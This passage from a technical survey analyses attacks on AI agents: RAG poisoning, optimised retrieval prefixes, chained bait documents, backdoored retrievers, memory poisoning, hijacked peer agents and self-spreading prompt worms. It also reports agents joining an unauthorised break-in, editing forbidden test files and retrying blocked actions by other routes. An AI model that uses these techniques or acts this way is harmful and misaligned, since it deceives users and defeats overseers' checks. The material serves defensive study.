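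A result controller decides which results the agent receives. This could be the operator of a search service, someone who has compromised the connection to it, or the supplier of a tampered embedding model.

| | Contributor | Direct writer | Result controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the text of an entry | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless limited to existing entries |
| Chooses its vector | Only through the wording | Yes | Doesn't need to |
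| Chooses its recorded source and date | Usually not | Yes | Yes, if they can rewrite results |
| Removes honest passages | Only by outranking them | Yes | Yes, if they control the whole list |
| Leaves evidence in the store | Yes | Yes, unless they delete it later | No |

Luo and colleagues assign level C1 to attackers who contribute to the open web and level C3 to those who insert search results. They put attacks that compromise the search index itself out of scope, so an attacker who writes directly to the index has no level.

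### PoisonedRAG's two conditions

Zou and colleagues describe PoisonedRAG as the first attack to corrupt the knowledge of a RAG system. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, such as "Tim Cook" for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", and adds a few passages to the store. Each passage must rank among the top k for the question (the retrieval condition) and cause the model to give the false answer when given the passage (the generation condition).

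The conditions can conflict, since a copy of the question would rank very high but contain no answer. The researchers therefore built each passage P by joining two texts, S and I. GPT-4 wrote I, a short false account of about 30 words, and rewrote it until a model gave the wanted answer after reading it. For an attacker with no access to the retriever, S was the question.

The tests used three collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages, with 100 questions for each and five planted passages per question. The software retrieved five passages at a time. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the attack success rate was 97%, 99% and 91% on the three collections. The results for simpler attacks on the first collection show why both conditions matter.

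| What the attacker planted (five copies or variants) | Share of the retrieved passages that were the attacker's | False answer given |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false account alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| The question followed by the false account | 96% | 97% |

The paper emphasises that five planted passages were enough to corrupt a store of millions. The model was given only five passages from the store, and on average 4.8 of them came from the attacker, so it had almost nothing to compare the false account with. A large store protects against this attack only if it contains legitimate passages that rank high enough to be among the five retrieved.

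The attacker needs only a contributor's powers, although Zou and colleagues also mention insiders who could add texts to a company's private store. But the attacker must know the question's exact wording and get five passages indexed. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) relaxed the second requirement with an attack called CorruptRAG, which plants a single passage per question and, according to the paper, still outperforms earlier attacks.

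### Text that is never retrieved

PoisonedRAG's false accounts were about the subject of the question, which helped them rank well. An attacker who wants the agent to run a command has a harder time getting the text retrieved, because a command has little to do with what users ask. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested malicious texts on 11 standard search collections and found that natural questions never retrieved them unless the texts had been specially prepared. Many earlier experiments avoided this problem, for example by having the user ask for the latest email when the attacker's email was the latest.

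Their solution is a short prefix whose only purpose is to get the text retrieved. For a question q, an embedding model E and a malicious text D, they look for the prefix x that maximises

f(x) = sim(E(q), E(x ‖ D)),

where ‖ means joining the texts. Trying every possible prefix would take far too long, so they use a method of guided random sampling:

1. For each position in the prefix, give every token the same probability.
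2. Draw a batch of prefixes at random, get their vectors from the embedding provider and compute f for each.
3. Keep the best-scoring fraction.
4. At each position, make the tokens that appear in the best prefixes more likely, and draw again.

The attack needed as few as ten tokens. It got a single planted text into the top five results nearly every time, across all 11 collections and 8 embedding models, and cost as little as $0.21 per question on OpenAI's service. In one test, a user asked a GPT-4o agent to summarise emails on a common subject. In about 80% of trials, one poisoned email made the agent send out the keys for logging in to other computers.

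Chang and colleagues found that repeating the question, as PoisonedRAG does, helped only modestly. The two papers' results probably differ because a false account already resembles the question, while an unrelated command makes the combined text's vector less similar to the question's.

The attacker in this study cannot read the store, which is a realistic assumption for someone who emails a company. The attacker must also know the question and have access to the right embedding model. A supplier could guess that an employee will ask about bearing prices and try the few embedding services that most companies use. A company would learn more about its own risk from how much the attack's success rate drops when the guess is slightly wrong than from the rate for a known question.

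### Agents that rewrite their queries

Agents often rewrite the user's question into several queries. The agent may then never retrieve a planted passage that ranks first for the original question, or may retrieve it once among many legitimate sources.

In *KidnapRAG*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects older attacks. They tested two search agent designs, each with two models, on three sets of multi-step questions. PoisonedRAG got the agent to give the attacker's answer in 0% to 10% of cases, while their own attack, KidnapRAG, succeeded in 23% to 78%.

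KidnapRAG plants documents for the agent to find in sequence. The attacker first asks the agent the question and notes which search queries it writes. They then publish "bait" documents that match those queries and recommend a further search on an obscure topic. Only the attacker has written about that topic, so the agent's next search finds another of their documents, which recommends a third search. The last document supplies the false answer. The attack works because the agent follows up on what it reads, the same behavior that made the older attack fail.

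The comparison probably exaggerates how well rewriting protects agents against PoisonedRAG. In the main experiment, the attacker's target answer was an undisclosed harmful response, whereas Zou and colleagues designed PoisonedRAG to produce plausible wrong answers. PoisonedRAG also lowered the share of correct answers by 7 to 24 percentage points in all twelve combinations of agent, model and question set. An attacker who only wants the agent to be wrong would count many of those cases as successes.

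According to the abstract, KidnapRAG's attacker can only publish documents, but the threat model also lets them submit the target question and watch the agent's queries and sources, as some commercial products allow. Someone attacking a public research product can do this, but a supplier who wants to mislead another company's purchasing assistant normally can't. The supplier is a contributor with less knowledge, so the 23% to 78% figures may not apply to them. The experiments also gave each attack five documents for every observed agent query, which is a lot for anyone who has to get each one indexed.

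### Attackers who choose the results

An attacker who controls the search results doesn't have to account for ranking or rewritten queries. Luo and colleagues describe SafeSearch, a 2026 benchmark by Dong and colleagues that inserts one unreliable website, written by a language model, into otherwise real search results. It has 300 test cases in five risk categories and covers three agent designs, from a fixed search procedure to deep research. The highest attack success rate was 90.5%, and the most dangerous material was misinformation that is hard to verify.

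That figure is the worst result among the systems tested. It also doesn't account for the chance that the agent never retrieves the page, so it isn't comparable with WARP's rates over all runs, which do.

At minimum, an attacker who controls search results can add one entry to the results of one search. In breadcrumbing, the attacker adds an entry to the results of every query, and the entries support one another, so an agent that searches again to confirm a claim finds apparent confirmation. Cross-checking can also fail when an attacker doesn't control the results but publishes enough pages. Luo and colleagues cite HAE-GEO, a test of ten search agents in which planted pages that corroborated each other made the agents worse at recognising suspicious evidence. Prompting the agents to verify claims led to more checking but rarely to corrections.

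An attacker can also control results by tampering with the retriever. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) studies a retriever whose poisoned training makes it favour a chosen document when a trigger is present. The attack added no text to the store because the chosen document, an ordinary article about Pavia Cathedral, was already there. With the trigger, agents retrieved the article in every round of searching for 99.8% to 100% of questions, however they changed their queries. Without the trigger, the article appeared for 1.8% to 2.7% of questions. The attack lowered answer scores by 22.5 to 30.1 points on a standard 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answer. The agents searched for about one extra round but did not recover the lost points.

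Someone inspecting the documents in such a store would find nothing wrong. Testing the retriever with ordinary questions would not reveal much either, because it behaves almost normally until the trigger appears.

### A guarantee for at most k′ malicious passages

Some defences promise more than a low success rate in tests. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result. For retrieval, let R be the k passages that an honest store returns for a question q, and let A(q, R) be the system's answer. The answer has a certificate of size k′ if

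A(q, R′) is correct for every R′ that differs from R in at most k′ passages.

The word "every" matters because it covers texts that nobody has thought of yet. RobustRAG, a 2024 defence by Xiang and colleagues, gives guarantees of this kind. Luo and colleagues explain that the system produces a separate answer from each retrieved passage, then combines the answers in a way that limits how far a few bad ones can change the outcome. The system must keep the passages apart because, if the model read all ten together, an instruction in one could affect how it treated the other nine.

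A plain majority vote shows how the limit works. Suppose the purchasing assistant looks up the price the company has agreed for its bearings and retrieves k = 10 passages. It reads each passage separately, and nine give €4.10 while an old price list gives €4.60. An attacker who replaces k′ passages can at most remove k′ votes for €4.10 and add k′ votes for €4.60.

| Malicious passages (k′) | Fewest possible votes for €4.10 | Most possible votes for €4.60 | Is the answer certain to be right? |
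|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | No |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | No |

In general, if c passages support the correct answer and r support the most popular wrong one, the vote is safe as long as

k′ < (c − r) / 2.

With c = 9 and r = 1, this allows three malicious passages. Even if all ten agreed, it would allow only four.

The guarantee depends on how often the correct answer appears in the store. If three of the ten passages mention the price and the other seven give no answer, the limit falls to one malicious passage. A supplier's bank account number may appear in only one contract, in which case c = 1 and the vote cannot tolerate any malicious passages. Public facts such as the name of a company's chief executive appear in many documents, so experiments that use them may overstate the protection a private index would get.

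An attacker who controls the index can set k′ = k. A direct writer could add ten entries with vectors copied from likely questions, or delete the honest passages. A result controller could return ten passages of their own. The certificate would then have to hold for any ten passages R′, so the system would have to give the same answer whatever it retrieved, which is possible only if it ignores its store. Better voting rules don't help, because the problem applies to any method that answers from the retrieved passages alone. To resist this attacker, the assistant would need evidence from outside the index, such as the bank's record of the supplier's account number.

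Contributors can exceed the limit too. PoisonedRAG's attacker filled an average of 4.8 of the 5 retrieved places, which is too many for any vote over those passages to withstand. CorruptRAG and Chang and colleagues each use a single malicious text, which fills one place. A vote can tolerate two if all five passages would agree without the attack. A company could try to keep k′, the number of malicious passages retrieved, small by accepting only one passage per contributor for each question, if it can trust the record of who contributed what.

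The certificate also covers only one round of retrieval, as Luo and colleagues point out. In an agent that searches repeatedly, a malicious passage can be outvoted on the answer and still influence the next query. KidnapRAG's bait documents only have to influence that query, because the later searches return mostly the attacker's documents.

### Memory as a store the agent writes itself

Agent memory often works like a retrieval store, and the main difference is who writes it. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) describe a session in which the assistant receives an input U, made up of a request and any attached material, and updates its memory M to

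M′ = M ∪ W(U, M).

W is the part of the system that selects what to save to memory. It may be the model itself, which calls a tool to save a note, or a separate program that reviews the conversation afterwards. In a later session with a new input U′, the system retrieves the relevant records and the model uses them to answer.

An attack through memory therefore works only if the false record is written, retrieved in a later session, and acted on. Published attacks differ mainly in how they get the record written.

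| Attack | What the attacker controls at the start | How the false record gets into memory |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | Entries in the memory or document store | The attacker writes it |
| MINJA | Requests to the agent | The agent saves the attacker's exchange with it |
| Sleeper memory poisoning | A document that the victim gives the agent | The agent saves a false "fact" from the document |

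AgentPoison is a 2024 attack by Chen, Xiang and colleagues that plants backdoors in an agent's memory or knowledge base. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) note that AgentPoison assumes direct access to the system. Because the attacker writes records directly, the writing step can't fail, and the attack's results depend only on whether the agent retrieves the record and acts on it.

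### Ordinary users and shared memory

MINJA, published in 2025 by Dong, Xu and colleagues, requires only an ordinary user's access. It works on agents that save past exchanges and reuse them as examples. Sunil and colleagues explain it with an agent that looks up hospital records and shares one memory among all staff. The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a remark that A's data is now stored under patient B's number. If the agent accepts the remark, it looks up B and saves the exchange. The attacker repeats the question with shorter and shorter remarks, so the saved exchanges look increasingly ordinary. When a doctor later asks about patient A, the agent retrieves these exchanges as examples and may return B's data.

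According to Sunil and colleagues, MINJA's original tests had success rates of over 95% for getting records into memory and, on most datasets, over 70% for making the agent give the wrong result. Chu gives the rate for getting records into memory as 98.2%. The attacker can only type requests at the start, but ends up influencing what the agent tells other people.

This attack depends on users sharing a memory. If each user has a separate memory, an attacker who types false records into their own misleads only themselves. But if a company's purchasing assistant has one memory for the whole department, any employee who can use the assistant could write records that everyone else relies on.

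### A document read in an earlier session

Anyone whose documents the user reads can still plant false entries in private memory. In what Pulipaka and colleagues call sleeper memory poisoning, the attacker adds text to a document, web page or email, and the text causes the assistant to save a false statement about the user. One of the paper's examples is a record that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. The attacker cannot read or write the memory directly, knows nothing about its contents and takes no part in the later session when the assistant uses the false statement.

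The researchers used two language models to develop the text. One proposed a template, and the other examined the failures and suggested why the assistant hadn't saved the record. The resulting template works with any false statement and any document. The researchers tested it on 700 pairs, each combining a false statement with a document such as a news article, a legal filing or code. For the later sessions, they placed the records the assistant had saved among harmless ones and started a new conversation.

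The table shows results for assistants that write their own memory. The last column covers later tasks related to the false record, which ran in a simulated environment where the agent could use tools.

| Model | Saved a false preference or belief | Saved a false rule about actions | Acted on the false rule once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
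| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

The paper's introduction gives 60% to 89% as the rate at which agents retrieved the false records, but in the results this range is the share of sessions in which agents acted on a retrieved record. The actual retrieval rate was 90% to 98% for related tasks and 3% to 18% for unrelated ones, so most false records stay inactive until the user raises the subject.

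Pulipaka and colleagues also measured all three steps together. For related tasks, the attack changed the assistant's conversation in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases, depending on the model, and its actions in 3.0% to 66.0%. These are the most direct measurements of how often a content author can reach a channel they have no permission to write to. The rates cover only cases where the user has already given the assistant the document, so the rate for a supplier who sends out poisoned quotations would be lower.

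The effort put into the text mattered as much as access to the document. A simpler attack, which placed the false statement in an invented user review, got GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to save a false preference less than 5% of the time. The software around the model mattered too. When a separate program managed the memory, the more elaborate attack's success rate for false preferences fell to between 13.6% and 86.4%. GPT-5.5 also saved fewer false records when the researchers gave it the document format and memory instructions of other companies' assistants.

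The researchers tried some of the attacks by hand on commercial products, and the false record was saved in 24 of 25 cases on both ChatGPT and Claude. They chose attacks that had already worked in the main experiment, so the result shows that the method works on real products but not how often. Stronger instructions against saving memories from outside text helped a lot with some models. On Kimi K2.6, one set of instructions reduced the success rate for false preferences to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the attacker developed the text against those instructions.

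### Memory that already holds legitimate records

Early tests of MINJA used an agent with little in its memory, which makes a false record easy to retrieve. Sunil and colleagues repeated the attack on the hospital agent, first with an empty memory and then with six legitimate records, four of them general health queries and two about the patient under attack. The table shows how often the agent used the wrong patient's data.

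| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved per question | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 52.9% |
| Six legitimate records | 3 | 6.7% | 0% |
| Six legitimate records | 5 | 20% | 13.3% |
| Six legitimate records | 10 | 38% | 27.3% |

The decline from 62% to 6.7% is large, and Sunil and colleagues conclude that a hospital system with millions of records would be much harder to attack. They have little evidence for this. They tested one pair of patients and one question, with two small, older models. They wrote 50 versions of the attack, but several of the percentages don't match a whole number of successes out of 50, so it's unclear how many trials each percentage is based on.

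The agent also retrieved records by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into another. This favours records that mention only patient A over the false records, which also contain B's number. An embedding model could rank them quite differently.

Pulipaka and colleagues' results suggest that the mere presence of legitimate records doesn't protect an agent. Their false records were also stored among harmless ones, and the system still retrieved them for at least 90% of related tasks. This is probably because a false record competes only with records on the same subject. The hospital agent had two records about the patient, and those probably protected it more than the other four did. A million records about other patients might add very little protection. If the purchasing assistant has dealt with a supplier for years, a false note about that supplier would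 compete with many true ones, but a false note about a new supplier might be the only one it has.

Retrieving more records also weakened the protection, because the false records then entered the context window along with the legitimate ones. An attacker with direct write access can delete the legitimate records, so any protection those records give applies only to attackers who have to go through the agent.

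Sunil and colleagues also tried having a model rate how trustworthy each new record was before saving it. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, which kept out malicious records but left the memory useless. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, all with perfect trust scores, and 54 of those 82 came from the attacker.

### From a saved record to the choice of tools

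Besides supplying a wrong fact, a false record can influence which tools an agent uses. *From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who has no access to the memory store and can only interact with the agent in ordinary ways. Those interactions may lead the agent to save a rule such as "always use Tool X". The researchers gave the agent a safe and a risky version of each of 36 tools, got it to save a preference for the risky one, and then started a new conversation with a harmless task.

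The tests covered GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each in two software frameworks. In every combination, the agent chose the risky tool in at least 35 of the 36 tasks. It never did so when its memory was empty or held only harmless records. Since each test began with no conversation history, the saved rule must have caused the change. Rules about the order of tools, such as making a transfer before the audit that should precede it, worked in only 19 to 25 of the 36 tasks.

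These rates apply once a rule is in memory, so they don't measure how hard it is to get one saved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 6.5% of the rules about actions that Pulipaka and colleagues hid in documents. An agent that rarely saves such rules is much safer than Xu and colleagues' figures alone suggest.

Once saved, though, the rule still determined the agent's choice after more than 30 further rounds of interaction, and telling the agent to stop using the risky tool did not fix the problem in any of the tests. Such a correction changes the current conversation but leaves the saved rule in place for the next one. If a supplier's email has led the purchasing assistant to save a rule about which payment tool to use, the company has to find and delete that record.

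## Attackers who control another agent in the system

The purchasing assistant negotiates with a supplier's agent. A larger company might also divide its own work among several agents, with one reading documents, another running programs and a third making payments. An adversarial peer is an agent whose messages, results or requests work against the receiving agent's user.

The supplier's agent is meant to argue for a higher price, and the company accepts this when it agrees to negotiate. The agent becomes adversarial if it lies about the goods or tries to make the assistant do something outside the negotiation, such as open a confidential contract. An exaggerated claim about how fast bearings are selling falls between ordinary bargaining and adversarial behavior.

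Threat models often leave out attackers who control another agent in the system. Dehghantanha lists messages between agents as an attack surface, with weak authentication as a typical precondition, but has no adversary class for a peer agent.

### Four kinds of adversarial peer

| Kind | What the attacker controls at the start | Example | Would signed messages help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile peer | The whole agent, including its instructions and every message | A fraudster registers as a supplier and runs a negotiating agent | No |
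| Hijacked peer | Content that an honest owner's agent reads | An email takes over a real supplier's agent | No |
| Message tampering | The connection between two honest agents | Someone changes the account number in a message on its way | Yes |
| Misbehaving peer | Nothing, because there is no outside attacker | The company's own document agent breaks a rule to finish its task | No |

An attacker who tries to hijack a peer starts as a content author and gains a peer's position only if the first attack works. Suppose a poisoned document hijacks the supplier's agent 10% of the time, and the hijacked agent then deceives the purchasing assistant in 70% of conversations. The whole attack works 7% of the time, but an experiment that starts with the peer already hijacked would measure a 70% success rate.

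The purchasing assistant may receive the same messages from a hostile peer as from a hijacked one. The difference matters more to the company than to the assistant, because the company would stop dealing with a fraudulent supplier but warn an honest one whose agent had been hijacked.

Tampering is the easiest of the four to prevent, because a digital signature lets the receiver detect any change. Signatures don't protect against a hostile or hijacked agent, because it can validly sign its own messages. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), which presents a system for authorising agents' actions, lets the attacker control messages between agents but treats the connection that carries them as trusted. Its threat model therefore covers a hijacked sender but not someone who breaks into the connection.

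Tampering is harder to distinguish from a bad peer when messages pass through intermediaries. Piccardo, Italiano and Martino (2026) point out in *The Agentic Kill Chain* that a message may go through several agents before it reaches its target, and that each can add, remove or change content. If the supplier's offer reaches the purchasing assistant through a broker's agent, a hijacked broker can rewrite it. The supplier's signature would reveal the change only if the broker had to forward the original offer unchanged. If the broker's job is to summarise offers, the summary carries the broker's signature instead.

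### What a peer has that a content author lacks

Many agents use the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), a standard developed by Google, to find one another and delegate tasks. A2A can check which agent is making a request, but a hijacked agent passes this check with its own valid credentials. Piccardo and colleagues argue that A2A has no way to check why an agent is making a request, or whether the request suits that agent's role.

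The identity check also happens outside the language model. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) explains that an A2A sender proves its identity in a header that travels alongside the message. Anything the model reads about the sender is ordinary text with no cryptographic link to that proof.

How much an attacker gains from another agent's identity depends on the receiving system's policy. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of prompt injection attacks, treats a message from another agent as a trusted or untrusted source depending on that policy. It adds that trusting a source doesn't authorise every instruction it contains. For example, a company can trust its document agent to report what a contract says without letting it order a payment.

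A peer can also adapt its arguments, because it gets an answer to each message. A salesperson who emails the purchasing assistant may get answers too, but a peer gets them faster, and the assistant expects a long exchange with it.

Experiments differ in how much of this advantage they give the adversary. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) puts one compromised agent into a multi-round debate and tells it to defend a plausible wrong answer. The compromised agent has the same length limit as the honest agents, so it can't gain influence by writing more. The adversaries in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) also interact with the other agents while presenting a fixed answer as their own view. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), one agent reads the opinions of five peers in random order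 and then decides. The peers can't respond to its doubts, so this design tests the influence of several opinions but not the effect of adapting them. All three designs concern arguments about the right answer to a question. A peer that asks for an action poses a different risk.

Delegated authority makes requests for action dangerous. An employee who asks a planning agent to restock the warehouse has indirectly authorised the orders that agent passes to other agents. If someone hijacks the planning agent, its request for a payment goes to agents that normally receive such requests. Some designs limit this danger. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system, for example, a message carries no authority of its own.

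Agents sometimes share memory. An attacker who controls only the content agents read has to get an agent to save a false record, but an attacker who has hijacked an agent with access to that memory may be able to write false records directly or delete true ones.

### How a hijacked agent passes an attack on

Suppose the company's document agent can search contracts but can't run programs, and a second agent can run programs but never sees the contracts. An attacker hides an instruction in a contract. The document agent reads it but lacks the tool to carry it out, so it sends a short request to the second agent, which normally carries out the document agent's requests.

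Separating the two agents was a reasonable precaution, since the agent that reads outside text has no dangerous tools. But the separation also prevents the agent that acts from seeing that the command came from a contract, or that the surrounding text was meant to manipulate its reader.

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, built a system of this kind and compared it with two more familiar attacks. In each case the attacker wanted an agent with access to a computer's command line to install malware. They tested 18 models, released or updated between November 2024 and July 2025:

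- OpenAI: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini
- Anthropic: Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus
- Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro
- Mistral: Magistral Medium, Mistral Large, Mistral Small and Devstral 24B
- Others: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4, Qwen3 14B, Qwen3 30B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 70B adapted for tool use

| Attack | How the command reaches the agent that runs it | Models that ran the malware at least once |
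|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | In the user's message | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Retrieval backdoor | In hidden text in a retrieved document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Request from a peer | From another agent that retrieved the poisoned document | 18 of 18 (100%) |

Llama 4 resisted the first two attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 resisted only the retrieval backdoor. All three ran the malware when another agent asked them to. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy and apply weaker safety standards to them than to people.

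The researchers wrote six versions of the malicious prompt, ran each up to three times, and counted a model as vulnerable if any run succeeded, so the percentages are not success rates per attempt. A model that ran the malware in only 5% of independent attempts would have about a 60% chance of counting as vulnerable after 18 attempts. The percentages therefore don't distinguish models that almost always comply from models that rarely do.

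The best single prompt for the retrieval backdoor worked on 14 of the 18 models (77.8%), while the best one for the peer attack worked on all 18. This makes it less likely that the peer attack came out ahead only because the researchers tried several prompts.

The comparison still doesn't show that trust in peers caused the higher compliance. In the retrieval attack, the agent that could run the command also read text urging it to ignore what it knew or to act without asking. That text might have made the agent suspicious, and the peer attack left it out. The researchers also changed the agent's job in the peer attack, telling it only to carry out the other agent's instructions and return the output. Either change could have raised compliance, so the claim that the design isolates trust between agents is too strong.

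One of the paper's tests counts against the idea that agents have a general trust in their peers. The researchers replaced the command line with a tool meant only to check whether another computer responds. With GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the direct and retrieval attacks still worked, but the peer attack failed on all three. The second agent took the network address it needed from the request and ignored the rest. When the researchers supplied a file-search tool that can also run commands, the peer attack worked on all three models. The outcome depended on the second agent's tools and how it understood its job, as well as on who was asking.

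### Attacks that copy themselves

A hijacked agent can also pass the instructions that hijacked it to the next agent, which then does the same. Lupinacci and colleagues credit *Prompt Infection*, an earlier paper by Lee and colleagues, with showing that malicious prompts can copy themselves across connected agents in this way. More capable models carried out the attack more effectively. According to Lupinacci and colleagues, the spread in that experiment depended on the agents' surroundings as well as on the messages between them.

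Whether such an attack grows depends on how many agents each infected one reaches. If an infected agent contacts m new agents and infects each with probability p, it produces on average

R = m × p

new infections. The number of infected agents tends to grow when R is above 1 and to die out when it is below 1.

*AgentWorm* (2026) tested a self-copying attack on several copies of OpenClaw, each with its own configuration, on one isolated computer. The attack arrived through a web page, a malicious skill or a direct message, and had one of three harmful aims. The researchers scripted the first agent's infection and measured what the other agents then did on their own. They ran 2,250 trials across five models, an average of 50 for each of the 45 combinations of route, aim and model.

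*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the attack succeeded from end to end in 63% of trials, and in 82% when it arrived as a skill. It could save itself among the settings an agent reads at startup, and it then survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this. Attacks through web pages and skills spread across an average of more than four agents in succession. The tests stopped at five agents, so these attacks might have spread further. Attacks by direct message averaged three agents because the wording degraded as agents passed it on.

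The strongest warning in the agents' instructions reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. If those rates applied to every contact, the attack would grow if each infected agent reached only two others without the warning (R = 1.3), or three with it (R = 1.11). A defence that looks useful for one agent may therefore be too weak to stop an attack from spreading among many. These figures are only a rough guide, because real agents also meet others that are already infected or run on different models.

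Blocking the harmful action doesn't necessarily stop the attacker's instructions from spreading. When a filter prevented agents from running the attacker's commands, some still kept the instructions and passed them on. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* calls such an agent an "asymptomatic carrier". A company that checks only for damage would miss it, and it could become harmful later if someone gave it more permissions.

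### Attacks over the Agent-to-Agent protocol

Some weaknesses are in the rules agents use to communicate, so they affect even software that follows those rules correctly. Han cites A2ABreak, a security analysis that found 11 such flaws in A2A. One lets material from one client enter another client's conversation. Another causes the original requester's identity to be lost when an agent delegates a task to a second agent, which delegates it to a third. Agents can also advertise unverified abilities and so attract tasks and the data that come with them, much as a malicious tool can with a persuasive description.

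These flaws show what an attacker could do, but not how often a model would comply. Han's experiments address that by giving the attacker an agent with a valid credential, the position of a hostile peer. The attacking agent asks another agent to install a new tool. If the attack fully succeeds, the attacker receives a planted confidential file.

Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, made 900 attempts with three versions of this attack on three kinds of agent software, each running five models from Chinese companies. The attack fully succeeded 27% of the time (12% on Hermes, 24% on OpenClaw and 45% on Claude Code). About half of the attempts failed because the model refused, and in another 9% the model complied but the software around it blocked the action. After being blocked, the model often tried to reach the same result another way. Han designed the attacks to produce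 a range of outcomes, so a determined attacker might do better.

Hermes adds a label to each A2A message, warning the model that the sender is untrusted. The three kinds of software also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't show the label's effect. In *The Envelope Layer*, Han therefore ran the same attack on OpenClaw and Claude Code with no label, a weak label and a strong label. The weak label only identified the message as having come over A2A. The strong label named the peer and marked it as untrusted, and the system prompt explained the label. These are the rates at which the confidential file reached the attacker, each from 100 runs.

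| Agent software | No label | Weak label | Strong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 73% | 49% | 18% |
| Claude Code | 68% | 32% | 2% |

The attacker's text was the same throughout, so the label probably caused most of the difference. Han collected the unlabelled results on a different day from the others, but agents without a label also did worst in a separate comparison within one day.

Han also let the attacker add a line claiming that the message came directly from the user. Across all the software tested, the forged line reduced the strong label's benefit but did not eliminate it, though the effect varied by kind of software. The attacker used one fixed line, and an attacker who revised it after failures would probably do better.

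Past experience had an even larger effect than the label. An agent was more likely to go along with the attack if its memory recorded that a similar task had gone well, and less likely if it recorded a failure. With both records in memory, agents behaved mostly as they did with neither. Han tested this with one model and 20 runs per condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect holds more widely, a hostile peer could benefit from sending several harmless requests first, and one successful attack could make the next easier.

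### Whether models obey peers more than tools

None of these experiments shows whether the same sentence is more dangerous when it comes from a peer agent than when it appears in a tool's result, which a company would want to know when deciding where to put its strongest checks. Lupinacci and colleagues changed the text and the agent's job along with the source. *The Envelope Layer* held the text constant, but every message came from a peer.

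*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* tests three channels on Hermes without a warning label. The attack succeeded in 60% of runs through A2A, 95% through a tool and 35% through memory. These figures can't be used to rank the channels because each describes a different part of an attack. The A2A test began with a request to install a malicious tool, while the tool test began with that tool already installed, so the attacker had less left to do. The memory test repeated the A2A attack after planting a record of an earlier success.

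The closest test with identical text is *Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026), which placed the same malicious instruction either in the user's message or in a tool's description or output. It tested ten open-weight models on 98 cases, with the same tools in both conditions. Models obeyed the instruction less often when it came through a tool, by an average of 11.6 percentage points for models whose developers had trained them specifically for tool use and 35.8 points for the others.

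Syed and Yasaei also report that instructions in tool descriptions worked far more often than instructions in tool outputs (53.3% versus 6.7% for the models trained for tool use). The first rate comes from 50 cases and the second from 24 cases of a different attack, so the instructions can't all have been the same, although Syed and Yasaei attribute the difference to location alone. The comparison with the user's message is better evidence that models weight channels differently.

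The study does not test messages from other agents. To do so, researchers would give one agent the same task, tools and system prompt in every run, and deliver the same words either as a tool result or as a message from another agent. They would also need to repeat the comparison with different instructions about peers in the system prompt, since an agent told to carry out its colleagues' requests will presumably do so more often than one told to treat them as strangers. Whether the agent complies may depend more on that instruction than on the channel.

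### Peers that misbehave without an attacker

A misbehaving peer agent can do harm even when no outsider has tampered with its inputs. The best-known case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that OpenAI's agents had broken into the company during a test of their cyber abilities. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the test would be scored.

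Prompted by the incident, *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether agents copy a peer's rule-breaking. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 3.8 Flash and had to repair software. Each of the seven tasks included a test that the agents could pass only by editing the test file, which their instructions prohibited.

In 104 runs, Zhang told the agent that a peer had edited the file, sometimes adding that the peer had been punished for it. None of the agents followed the example. In 52 other runs, a forged message claimed that someone had authorised the edit, and agents made the edit three times. GPT-5.6 Sol made two of those edits, and Gemini 3.8 Flash made the third but reversed it on its next turn.

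The 30 of 104 runs whose instructions did not say that a peer's behaviour gives no permission also had no violations, so that statement may not explain the result. A false claim of authority may be more dangerous than a bad example, although three edits are too few to establish this.

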